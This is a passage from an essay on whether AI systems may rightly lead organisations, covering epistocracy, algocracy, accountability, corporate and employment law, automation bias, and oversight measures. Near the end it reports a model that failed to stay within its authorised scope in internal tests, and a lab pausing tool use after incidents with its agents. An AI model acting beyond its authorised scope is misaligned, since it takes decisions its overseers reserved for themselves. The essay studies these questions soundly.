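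Brennan's reply avoids the fallacy, but it also weakens his argument's support for an AI leader. If the hospital's director and the AI are both competent, his principle gives no reason to prefer either. It would favour the AI only if the standard of competence rose. That could happen, since a surgeon who was competent in 1950 would not be competent today, and patients might one day consider a director incompetent for causing 15 more deaths than necessary.

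An AI can also pass Estlund's test more easily when anyone can check its results. After ten years of public records from hundreds of hospitals, it might be unreasonable to doubt that an AI schedules operations better than people do. But no such record could settle what a hospital's goals should be. Similarly, knowing how to reach a port does not entitle the ship's navigator to choose the passengers' destination.

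In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that Estlund overlooks some plausible kinds of epistocracy. According to Danaher, one of Lippert-Rasmussen's points is that a group may know best about only a few decisions, and only for a time. An AI could therefore have a good claim to authority over some decisions and none over others.

### A doctor's orders and a ship in a storm

Estlund points out that even a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent. A patient may refuse an operation that would save his life, and the surgeon's greater knowledge does not entitle her to operate anyway. Similarly, a patient would have a stronger reason to listen to an AI that diagnoses more accurately than any doctor, but he would still have no duty to obey it.

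A ship in a storm is different, because there is no time for everyone to consent and one person's refusal can drown the others. Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, describes a similar emergency in which a flight attendant, trying to help the injured after a plane crash, tells a passenger named Joe to do as she says, and he refuses. Estlund argues that because Joe was wrong to refuse, his refusal doesn't free him from the duty to obey, and she has authority over him as if he had consented. Estlund calls this normative consent.

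Joe must sometimes obey her even when she is wrong. If she tells him to fetch bandages, and he correctly thinks that finding water is more urgent, he should normally still fetch the bandages, though he would not have to obey if her mistake were very serious. If he had to obey only when she was right, he would be following good advice, and she would have no authority.

Nothing in this example seems to require the flight attendant to be human. If a ferry's AI knows which compartments are flooding and tells passengers which stairs to use, a passenger who ignores it and blocks the way does wrong. But the flight attendant's authority depends on her position and training as well as on what she knows. Even if Joe were a brilliant engineer with a higher IQ, he would not be in charge of the rescue. If he knows the fuel is about to catch fire, he should tell her and then help as she directs.

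A nurse might be wrong to refuse an AI's instructions in an emergency such as a resuscitation. She would have much more reason to object to its plan for next year's budget, because there is time to argue about it and reasonable people disagree about what the money is for. Leaders who want more power therefore have a motive to describe ordinary business as an emergency. If a chief executive says the company will go bankrupt unless it lets an AI decide everything, that may be true, but the staff should be able to ask for evidence.

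### The threat of algocracy

An AI might make excellent decisions that nobody affected by them could understand. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), calls a system of government algocratic when computer algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in it. People may still be formally in charge of such a system, and may have adopted it for good reasons.

Danaher's example is how Amazon stored goods in some of its warehouses. A person would probably keep books together and toys together. Amazon's software put each item wherever there was space and recorded the location. This saved space and time, but workers could no longer find anything without the software. They understood the system's purpose, but no individual could follow how it worked.

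Danaher thinks the same could happen in government, with more serious results. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can understand them and take part in making them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. Even if a tax algorithm is good at finding evaders, a man it selects for investigation must be able to examine and challenge the factors it used. Often he cannot, because the factors are secret, the system learned them from data in a form that even its programmers find hard to interpret, or the result depends on many programs working together.

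Danaher does not recommend giving up algorithms. They can catch tax evaders whom an overworked office would miss, and may be less biased than officials. He considers four ways to keep people involved:

| Proposed answer | Danaher's doubt |
|---|---|
| People review the algorithm's decisions | Reviewers may not understand them, and if only experts do, the public depends on the experts |
| Drugs or implants improve people's understanding | Modest improvements would not be enough to follow systems that work on billions of pieces of data |
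| Citizens record and monitor the authorities | Recordings provide more data but do not explain it |
| Everyone has an AI assistant to explain the other systems | Somebody else designs the assistant, and people may simply defer to it |

He thinks it might work best to combine a law allowing only algorithms that the ablest people can understand with enhancement that brings everyone else up to that level. He doubts that the enhancement technology will arrive in time. Today's drugs have small effects and embryo selection would take decades, which supports his doubt.

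AI assistants have improved much more than he expected enhancement to. A language model can explain a tax decision in plain words and answer questions about it. However, a convincing explanation may not describe what produced the decision, and the taxpayer cannot easily tell. Human leaders also give reasons that are not their real ones, but colleagues who know them can often guess when they do.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) objects that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of the rulers' duties to the public. A minister who conceals her reasons wrongs citizens because she owes them an explanation. An algorithm does not seem to have such duties, so the paper argues that critics of rule by algorithm need a different basis for their objection. They could object that somebody ought to owe the public an explanation,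 and that putting an algorithm in charge may leave nobody who does.

### Leaders who cannot be punished

A leader is accountable if she has to explain her decisions to people who can question her and make her face consequences. An AI can produce explanations, and its owner can switch it off, but it has no salary or reputation to lose, and there is no evidence that it can feel ashamed.

This matters less for some purposes than for others. Voters remove a bad minister partly to stop her from doing more harm, and an AI's owner can stop it more thoroughly by withdrawing every copy on the same day. Punishment also deters. A human director may check a safety report twice because she fears prison, whereas an AI's care has to come from its training. And people who have suffered harm often want the person responsible to admit it and bear some of the loss, but an AI loses nothing by apologising.

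The owners are the obvious people to hold accountable, because they chose the AI, profit from it and have something to lose. This is harder to justify when a machine learns from experience and then does something that nobody could have predicted. It seems unfair to blame its makers or users for the decision itself, and there is no point in blaming the machine. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in 2004 and called it a responsibility gap.

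Owners can still be to blame for putting such a system in charge, or for failing to watch it. Blaming them is enough only if they understand the AI well enough to notice when it goes wrong and are able to stop it. A shareholder who owns a thousandth of the company can do neither. The owners must also answer to the right people. If an AI closes a profitable factory to open a more profitable one abroad, the shareholders may be pleased, but nobody has to justify the decision to the workers. Legal liability can determine who pays, but paying the workers doesn't justify the decision to them.

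In government, elected politicians have the role that owners have in companies. Voters can dismiss a minister who relied on an AI, but this changes little if her successor keeps the same system and approves its drafts just as quickly.

### A choir, a country and a company

Estlund developed his requirement for states, which can force people to obey and which most people cannot easily leave. The requirement applies much less strongly to a choir. If the members vote to let an AI choose the music and run rehearsals, any authority it has comes from their agreement. A singer who objects can join another choir or sing at home. The members would be entitled to put the AI in charge even if it had no musical ability.

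A company's managers get their right to give orders from ownership and from the contracts employees have signed, so an owner can appoint an AI without showing that it is the best candidate. If employees are really free to leave, an engineer who asks why she should obey the AI can be told that she agreed to work there.

In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, so companies have governments too. She calls such a government private when the people under it have no say in how it works and those in charge don't have to answer to them. Many American employers can dismiss staff for almost any reason, including what they do or say outside work. Anderson thinks the right to resign is not enough to make this acceptable, and compares the opposite view to saying that Mussolini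 was not a dictator because Italians could emigrate.

Cowen, the economist who interviewed Altman, replies in the same book that Anderson exaggerates, since companies compete for workers and usually have to treat them decently to keep them. Each can be right about different workers. An AI researcher with three job offers is nearly as free as the singer, while a warehouse worker in a town with one large employer is closer to Anderson's description.

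AI leadership could make leaving a job less useful even when jobs are plentiful. A worker who resigns because of a harsh manager can usually expect a different one elsewhere. But if most companies in her industry use the same model to assign shifts and rate staff, she may change employers and still be managed by the same model. Her freedom to leave would then do less to justify the AI's authority, and she would have a stronger claim to a say in how it treats her. Anderson proposes giving workers such a say, and this remedy could apply to AI managers as well as human ones.

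### Enhanced people and equal status

Several of these objections don't apply to an enhanced person, who can go to prison, feel ashamed and lose an election. But unlike an AI, she might claim that her abilities make her a higher kind of being, and she might pass them on to her children.

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that moral equality depends on passing a threshold, such as being able to act on reasons and respond to the reasons of others. People already differ greatly in how well they do this, yet few people think a brilliant judge has a higher moral status than her gardener. On this view, becoming ten times as brilliant would not raise the judge's status, because she had already passed the threshold.

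Nicholas Agar, another philosopher, is less sure. A mouse matters more morally than a stone, and most people think a person matters more than a mouse, though the mouse cannot understand what sets people apart. Radically enhanced people might likewise reach a higher moral status that ordinary people cannot understand, and Agar takes this as a reason not to create them. His argument shows that such a status is conceivable, but it gives no evidence that one exists. Anyone who claimed to have reached it would be asking others to accept a superiority they could not check, and Estlund's requirement rules out authority on that basis.

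Buchanan is more concerned that enhancement could lead to unequal rights. People can have equal moral status and still have unequal rights, as adults and children do. If enhanced people became much more capable, they might decide that everyone else lacked the competence to vote, sign complicated contracts or hold office. Brennan's principle could then exclude people who are competent by today's standards.

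Embryo selection alone would be slow to produce a hereditary ruling group. Suppose 1 per cent of families use it, and their children average 8 IQ points more than other children, which is the top of the plausible range. About 7 per cent of these children would score above 130, compared with 2 per cent of the others, but they would make up only 3 per cent of everyone above 130. If the families married only among themselves and gained another 8 points in each of the next three generations, their share would rise to about a fifth. That would take around a century, and the gains might well shrink over time.

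Money and connections work faster than enhancement, and they already put heirs with lower test scores than other chief executives in charge of family firms. Enhancement could make such families harder to challenge, because they could say their children had earned their positions on merit. Mill wanted his examination for extra votes to be open to the poorest person in the country. She could still take it, but she would be competing with people whose parents had paid for an advantage before they were born.

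## Whether AI leadership can be prevented now

People who think an AI's greater ability gives it no right to lead still need a way to prevent it from leading. Keeping AI out of formal office is easy, and company law in most large economies already does so. Limiting which decisions an AI makes while a human formally holds the office is also possible, but it takes time and money every week, and few laws require it. Preventing more capable systems from being built would depend on a handful of developers and governments, and by autumn 2026 none had made an enforceable promise to stop building them.

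### AI systems that have held titles

In August 2022, the Chinese video game company NetDragon Websoft gave a virtual character called Tang Yu the title of "rotating CEO". NetDragon (2024) credits Tang Yu and a team of other "AI employees" with processing more than 300,000 approval forms, sending nearly 500,000 reminders and warnings, and evaluating and training staff. These tasks are algorithmic management, though the title suggests a more senior role.

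Meta-Guide's *NetDragon's Four-Year Experiment with Tang Yu as China's Only Virtual CEO*, which cites no sources, reports that Tang Yu still held the CEO title in April 2026, but only at a subsidiary, and that people still ran the parent company. It dates the same totals to 2022, so NetDragon may have been repeating old figures in 2024. It reports that the head of the programme admitted in December 2022 that Tang Yu could not yet learn and decide independently. Chinese company law bars anyone without full legal capacity from serving as a director or senior manager. Software has no legal capacity, so Tang Yu could not bind the company despite the title, and a person still had to sign on the company's behalf.

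Dictador, a Polish drinks company, appointed a humanoid robot called Mika as CEO. IoT World Today's *Humanoid Robot CEO Takes the Lead at Rum Company* quotes the company's website promising that Mika would be a board member. Polish law allows only human beings with full legal capacity on a company's management board, so Mika could not have voted validly on one. Morris (2023), in *Polish spirits company appoints AI as CEO*, called the appointment a PR stunt and reported that people kept the significant decisions, such as hiring and firing. Mika would mostly choose artists to design bottles.

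When the company announced the appointment of the actor Will Smith as global artistic director in January 2026, it had a human chief executive, Mariusz Jawoszek, according to Dictador (2026) and The Spirits Business. Smith's duties include bringing artists to the brand, which is close to what Mika was supposed to do.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister. Diella had started that January as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online services. Rama said it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". He told the New York Times that technology has no friends, does not accept coffee and does not fear reprisals, which is useful in "a country of cousins", according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026).

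DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported that the president's decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella as a member and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Diella therefore had no cabinet vote and no power to sign anything, and an IT expert told DW that it was "just a chatbot". In a later DW report, the same expert still saw no public evidence that it made decisions autonomously.

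Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice Diella uses, has since sued for €1 million. She said her contract covered an assistant on a website, not a government minister. An administrative court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed Bisha's case to continue, according to Ta Nea.

IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors also accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks. The investigation is still open, and Diella's own development is not among the suspect contracts. But the case exposes a weakness in Rama's argument that an AI has no cousins, because the people who write its instructions still have relatives they could favour. If Diella ever scores bids, those people could have more real authority over the result than the minister who signs it.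 As of August 2026, the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the decrees that mentioned Diella. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reported that the court rejected their request on 8 October 2026, leaving the decrees in force. The court published its reasons a month later. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), the judges found that Diella was never a member of the cabinet and has no legal personality. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes their conclusion that the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to Diella.

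The decrees therefore survived largely because the title had no legal effect. The court never examined the substance of the opposition's complaint. Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a natural person who takes political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image.

The majority did set limits for the future, holding that technology cannot create, transfer or replace a public power, and that the official who holds the power always remains responsible. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the court requires human oversight of public AI systems and a way to suspend them if somebody may have tampered with the data. The Lowy Institute's *Albania's AI-generated minister* had reported fears that politicians would blame avatars like Diella for unpopular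 decisions. The ruling gives politicians no legal basis for doing so, but it would not stop an official from signing every result that Diella produced.

### Who may sit on a board

About two thirds of America's 500 largest companies are incorporated in Delaware, where every director of a corporation must be a natural person. Germany's Stock Corporation Act also requires members of the management board to be natural persons, with full legal capacity, and makes the board run the company on its own responsibility. Britain's Companies Act requires only one director to be a natural person, and the others may be companies. A British firm could appoint a second company as a director and let an AI make that company's decisions, but the second company would need a human director too.

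These rules cover board seats. Delaware companies can choose their officers' titles, so a firm can call a chatbot its chief executive. Its directors would still be responsible for managing the company or supervising whoever does.

Reserving board seats for humans achieves little if they approve whatever an AI proposes. A British director who did so would probably breach the duty to exercise independent judgement. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court ruled against directors who had approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, after hearing a 20-minute talk and without reading the agreement. A court could rule the same way against directors who approve an AI's plans after a short presentation.

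The threat has weakened since then. A year after the case, Delaware began letting companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many did. Directors can also defend themselves by showing they relied in good faith on a report from an employee or a carefully chosen expert. The statute describes these experts as persons, and it is unsettled whether directors who relied on an AI's report would get the same protection.

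### A company without people

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued since 2014 that software could run a company with no person controlling it. His argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a form of business whose owners, known as members, can arrange its management almost as they like. A founder sets up an LLC and signs an operating agreement under which the company must follow a particular program's decisions. She gives the company money and then resigns as its only member. If the LLC survives her departure, the program controls a legal entity that can own property, sign contracts and sue.

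Under a model law that many states have used, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule, because the model law does not list it among the rules an agreement cannot change. If a court disagreed, the founder could set up two LLCs that own each other, so each always had a member.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, replied that Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts probably wouldn't accept a company without people. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, thought that Bayern was right and that governments could do little about it. American states compete for company registrations and often don't know who controls the companies they register. LoPucki expected entities run by algorithms to be most successful in crime, because there would be nobody to arrest.

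No court appears to have tested the scheme. In practice, the program would need a human front or have to use cryptocurrency, because American banks must identify a person who controls a business before opening an account for it. A state could block the scheme by requiring every LLC to have at least one human member or manager. This would place almost no burden on ordinary businesses, but a founder could still register in a state without the rule.

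### What the law says about managing staff

Employment and data protection law come closer to regulating real authority, because they cover how an employer makes decisions, not only who holds the office. Most of the rules apply to decisions that seriously affect a worker.

| Rule | What it restricts | What an employer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Decisions with serious effects that software makes alone, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws | Follow the software's advice after a person has considered the case |
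| EU Platform Work Directive | Software closing a worker's account, or suspending or ending the contract | Let software assign jobs and calculate pay, subject to human oversight |
| Employment duties in the EU AI Act | High-risk systems without trained human overseers, records and notice to staff | Let AI recommend whom to hire, promote or dismiss |
| California's ban of September 2026 | Firing decisions by AI alone | Use an AI's advice when a person decides |

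EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law, and it covers only people who work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers. The EU has postponed the AI Act's employment duties to 2 December 2027. The Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions from their faces, voices or other bodily data has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The ban does not cover text, so an AI manager may still look for signs of distress in an email.

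Courts have sometimes examined whether the human who approved a decision had any real part in making it. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that human involvement in Uber's dismissal of several drivers for suspected fraud was little more than symbolic, so Uber could not rely on it to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In the same year the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an AI's rating of an employee might count as the decision to dismiss her if the manager nearly always follows it.

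These rules mostly don't cover everyday management. Suppose Amazon used its staffing software in a European warehouse, and the software moved a packer to the trailers for an hour. The move would probably not affect her seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. The AI Act treats task assignment as high-risk when it is based on a worker's behaviour or personal traits, so software that used only parcel volumes might not count as high-risk. Nobody would have to approve the move, and the software could make hundreds of such decisions a day.

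### Whether human review works

Human review of an AI's output is a safeguard only if the reviewer catches mistakes. In a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 per cent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded only 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced about 45 per cent. Researchers call this excessive trust in a machine's output "automation bias".

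Experience reduced the problem in that study but did not eliminate it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed the earlier research in 2010, found automation bias in experts as well as beginners and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. They also found that people monitored machines too little mostly when they had other tasks at the same time, as managers usually do.

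Suppose software at a delivery company proposes to close 1,000 couriers' accounts a month, 50 of them by mistake. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each needs 83 hours a month. If she catches mistakes as often as the experienced radiologists did, she saves about 23 couriers, and the other 27 wrongly lose their work with her approval. She would probably catch more if she spent an hour on each case and telephoned the courier, but the company would then need nearly seven full-time reviewers.

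In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. He also thought that the policies make matters worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt flawed systems and letting them shift the blame to the employees who use them. Green proposed that an agency should have to show beforehand that using the algorithm is appropriate and present evidence that its form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

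His critique is strongest against rules that require only a human somewhere in the process. It is weaker where the reviewer has information the software lacks, as Amazon's warehouse managers did, or is better at the task, as people were in the experiment with bird photographs. A rule can also define review more strictly. Under regulations that California's privacy agency will apply to such decisions from January 2027, a human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, considers it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An inspector can check her training and authority from documents, but would have to plant some faulty cases to find out whether she considers the ones she reviews.

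### Who pays for an AI's mistakes

An organisation cannot usually escape liability by saying that an AI made the decision. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. He took the airline to a Canadian tribunal, where Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

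Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, people can also claim against the maker of an AI if a defect in it injures them or damages their property. The directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help a company that lost £10 million because an AI recommended a bad merger. The company would have to rely on its contract with the supplier, which may limit the supplier's liability to the price of the service.

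Liability gives owners a reason to watch their AI, but only when somebody can prove a loss. An employee who gets a slightly worse shift every week because of a flaw in the software has little to claim and may never find out about the flaw. Large firms can also treat occasional compensation as a running cost. If checking every decision costs £2 million a year and compensation for mistakes costs £500,000, liability alone gives the firm no financial reason to check.

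### What an organisation can do for itself

A board that wants to keep real authority can start by reserving some decisions for people, such as closing a site, dismissing somebody, borrowing above a certain sum, or changing the AI's instructions. Many boards already have such a list for their human executives. Human approval takes time, which matters little when closing a factory but a great deal when setting hourly prices. A spending limit also needs careful wording. If the AI may sign contracts of up to £100,000 each, it can commit the company to more than £1 million by signing eleven contracts of £95,000.

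Reserved decisions protect the board only if it has information that does not come from the AI. In 2015 Blue Bell, an American ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but according to the shareholders who later sued, the board had no system for hearing about food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2019. An AI that runs the factories and also writes the board's reports could leave directors just as uninformed. Directors could employ their own analysts and visit the factories unannounced. Five analysts might cost £500,000 a year, which is 0.1% of annual profits for a company that makes £500 million but 25% for one that makes £2 million.

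People also need regular practice without AI, or they lose the ability to disagree with it. In a study published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed at the same time, but loss of skill is a plausible explanation.

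The loan manager in the earlier example is right 70 per cent of the time, and the AI is right 90 per cent of the time. She could keep her skills by deciding 5 per cent of applications alone, and the bank would then make the right choice on 89 per cent of applications instead of 90.

Finally, an organisation has to be able to replace the system. A contract that lets it leave at a month's notice is useless if no one else can schedule the operations or pay the suppliers. The organisation needs its own copy of its data and of any notes the AI has made, a second system that staff have tested, and some people who could manage for a week without either system. It could practise the change once a year, like a fire drill. It would have to pay for a second system that it seldom uses, and the practice week would probably be expensive. A backup built on the same underlying model would save money but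 might have the same flaws.

These measures make a company slower or more expensive than a competitor without them, at least until something goes wrong. A law that applied to all companies would remove that disadvantage against domestic competitors, but not foreign ones. Hospitals, banks and public bodies are the most promising places to start, because they already have inspectors who could check whether the backup works.

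### Rules on enhancing people

The laws that keep machines off boards do not exclude enhanced people, who are natural persons. The existing limits on enhancement come from medical law. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved, and German law allows such tests only when there is a high risk of a serious hereditary disease or of losing the pregnancy. Neither country permits selecting embryos for intelligence, but the United States has no federal law against it.

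National rules on embryo screening are easy to get round. In December 2025 The Guardian reported that some patients at British clinics had asked for their embryos' genetic data and sent it to an American company, which ranked the embryos by predicted IQ, among other traits. The clinic cannot lawfully choose an embryo for its IQ, but it may not know why the parents prefer a particular embryo.

Countries restrict embryo editing much more tightly. Since 2015, Congress has barred American regulators from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui after he announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, and later made creating such babies a crime.

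Brain implants need approval as medical devices, which so far means trials in patients. But American doctors may use an approved device for purposes not on its label, so approval for people with ALS could give healthy customers a legal way to get one. A surgeon would still have to justify operating on a healthy person to implant a device that would not improve their thinking.

Once enhanced people exist, the law is more likely to protect them than to exclude them. American employers may not use genetic information when they hire or promote, so a board could not lawfully ask for a candidate's polygenic score, whether to favour or reject her. The available enhancements offer so little that the lack of stricter rules on them matters less for leadership than the gaps in the rules on AI.

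### Limits on building more capable systems

Developers could hold back the systems most likely to take over from human leaders. In September 2026 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. That would be a serious fault in an AI executive, which could then make decisions the board had reserved for itself.

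A developer may still be able to use a model after shelving its release, so OpenAI would not have to sell the model to make it the AI chief executive that Altman wants. A few days before the report about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had said it would pause tool use by its most capable models, along with other training and testing. Such a pause, if carried out, would keep those models from running any organisation. But OpenAI announced it voluntarily after incidents with its own agents, and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

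In his essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace across the industry. He proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between developers, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can report that a model is dangerous, but they cannot stop it unless someone gives them that power. Competition law and fear of rivals are obstacles to coordination, as they are to an agreement between company boards to slow down.

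On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it does not limit how capable the models may become. On the same day President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. An external auditor could still be useful, particularly one who published what the company's models were allowed to decide.

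A binding limit is technically plausible, because training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres and specialised chips that few companies make. The American and Chinese governments could therefore find most of the large projects if they agreed to look. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold further talks, but not to a limit. A limit imposed by one country would slow its own companies first, but it might still delay AI leadership by several years if those companies were well ahead.

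Even a complete halt to developing new AI models would leave the existing ones in place. They can already set prices, order stock and assign shifts, though unreliably, and people would go on improving the software around them. Some developers have published their models' weights, so companies everywhere have copies that no government or developer can withdraw. A halt could prevent an AI that surpasses every human chief executive, but the owner of a chain of shops could still leave her purchasing to the AI she already has and stop checking the orders it places.
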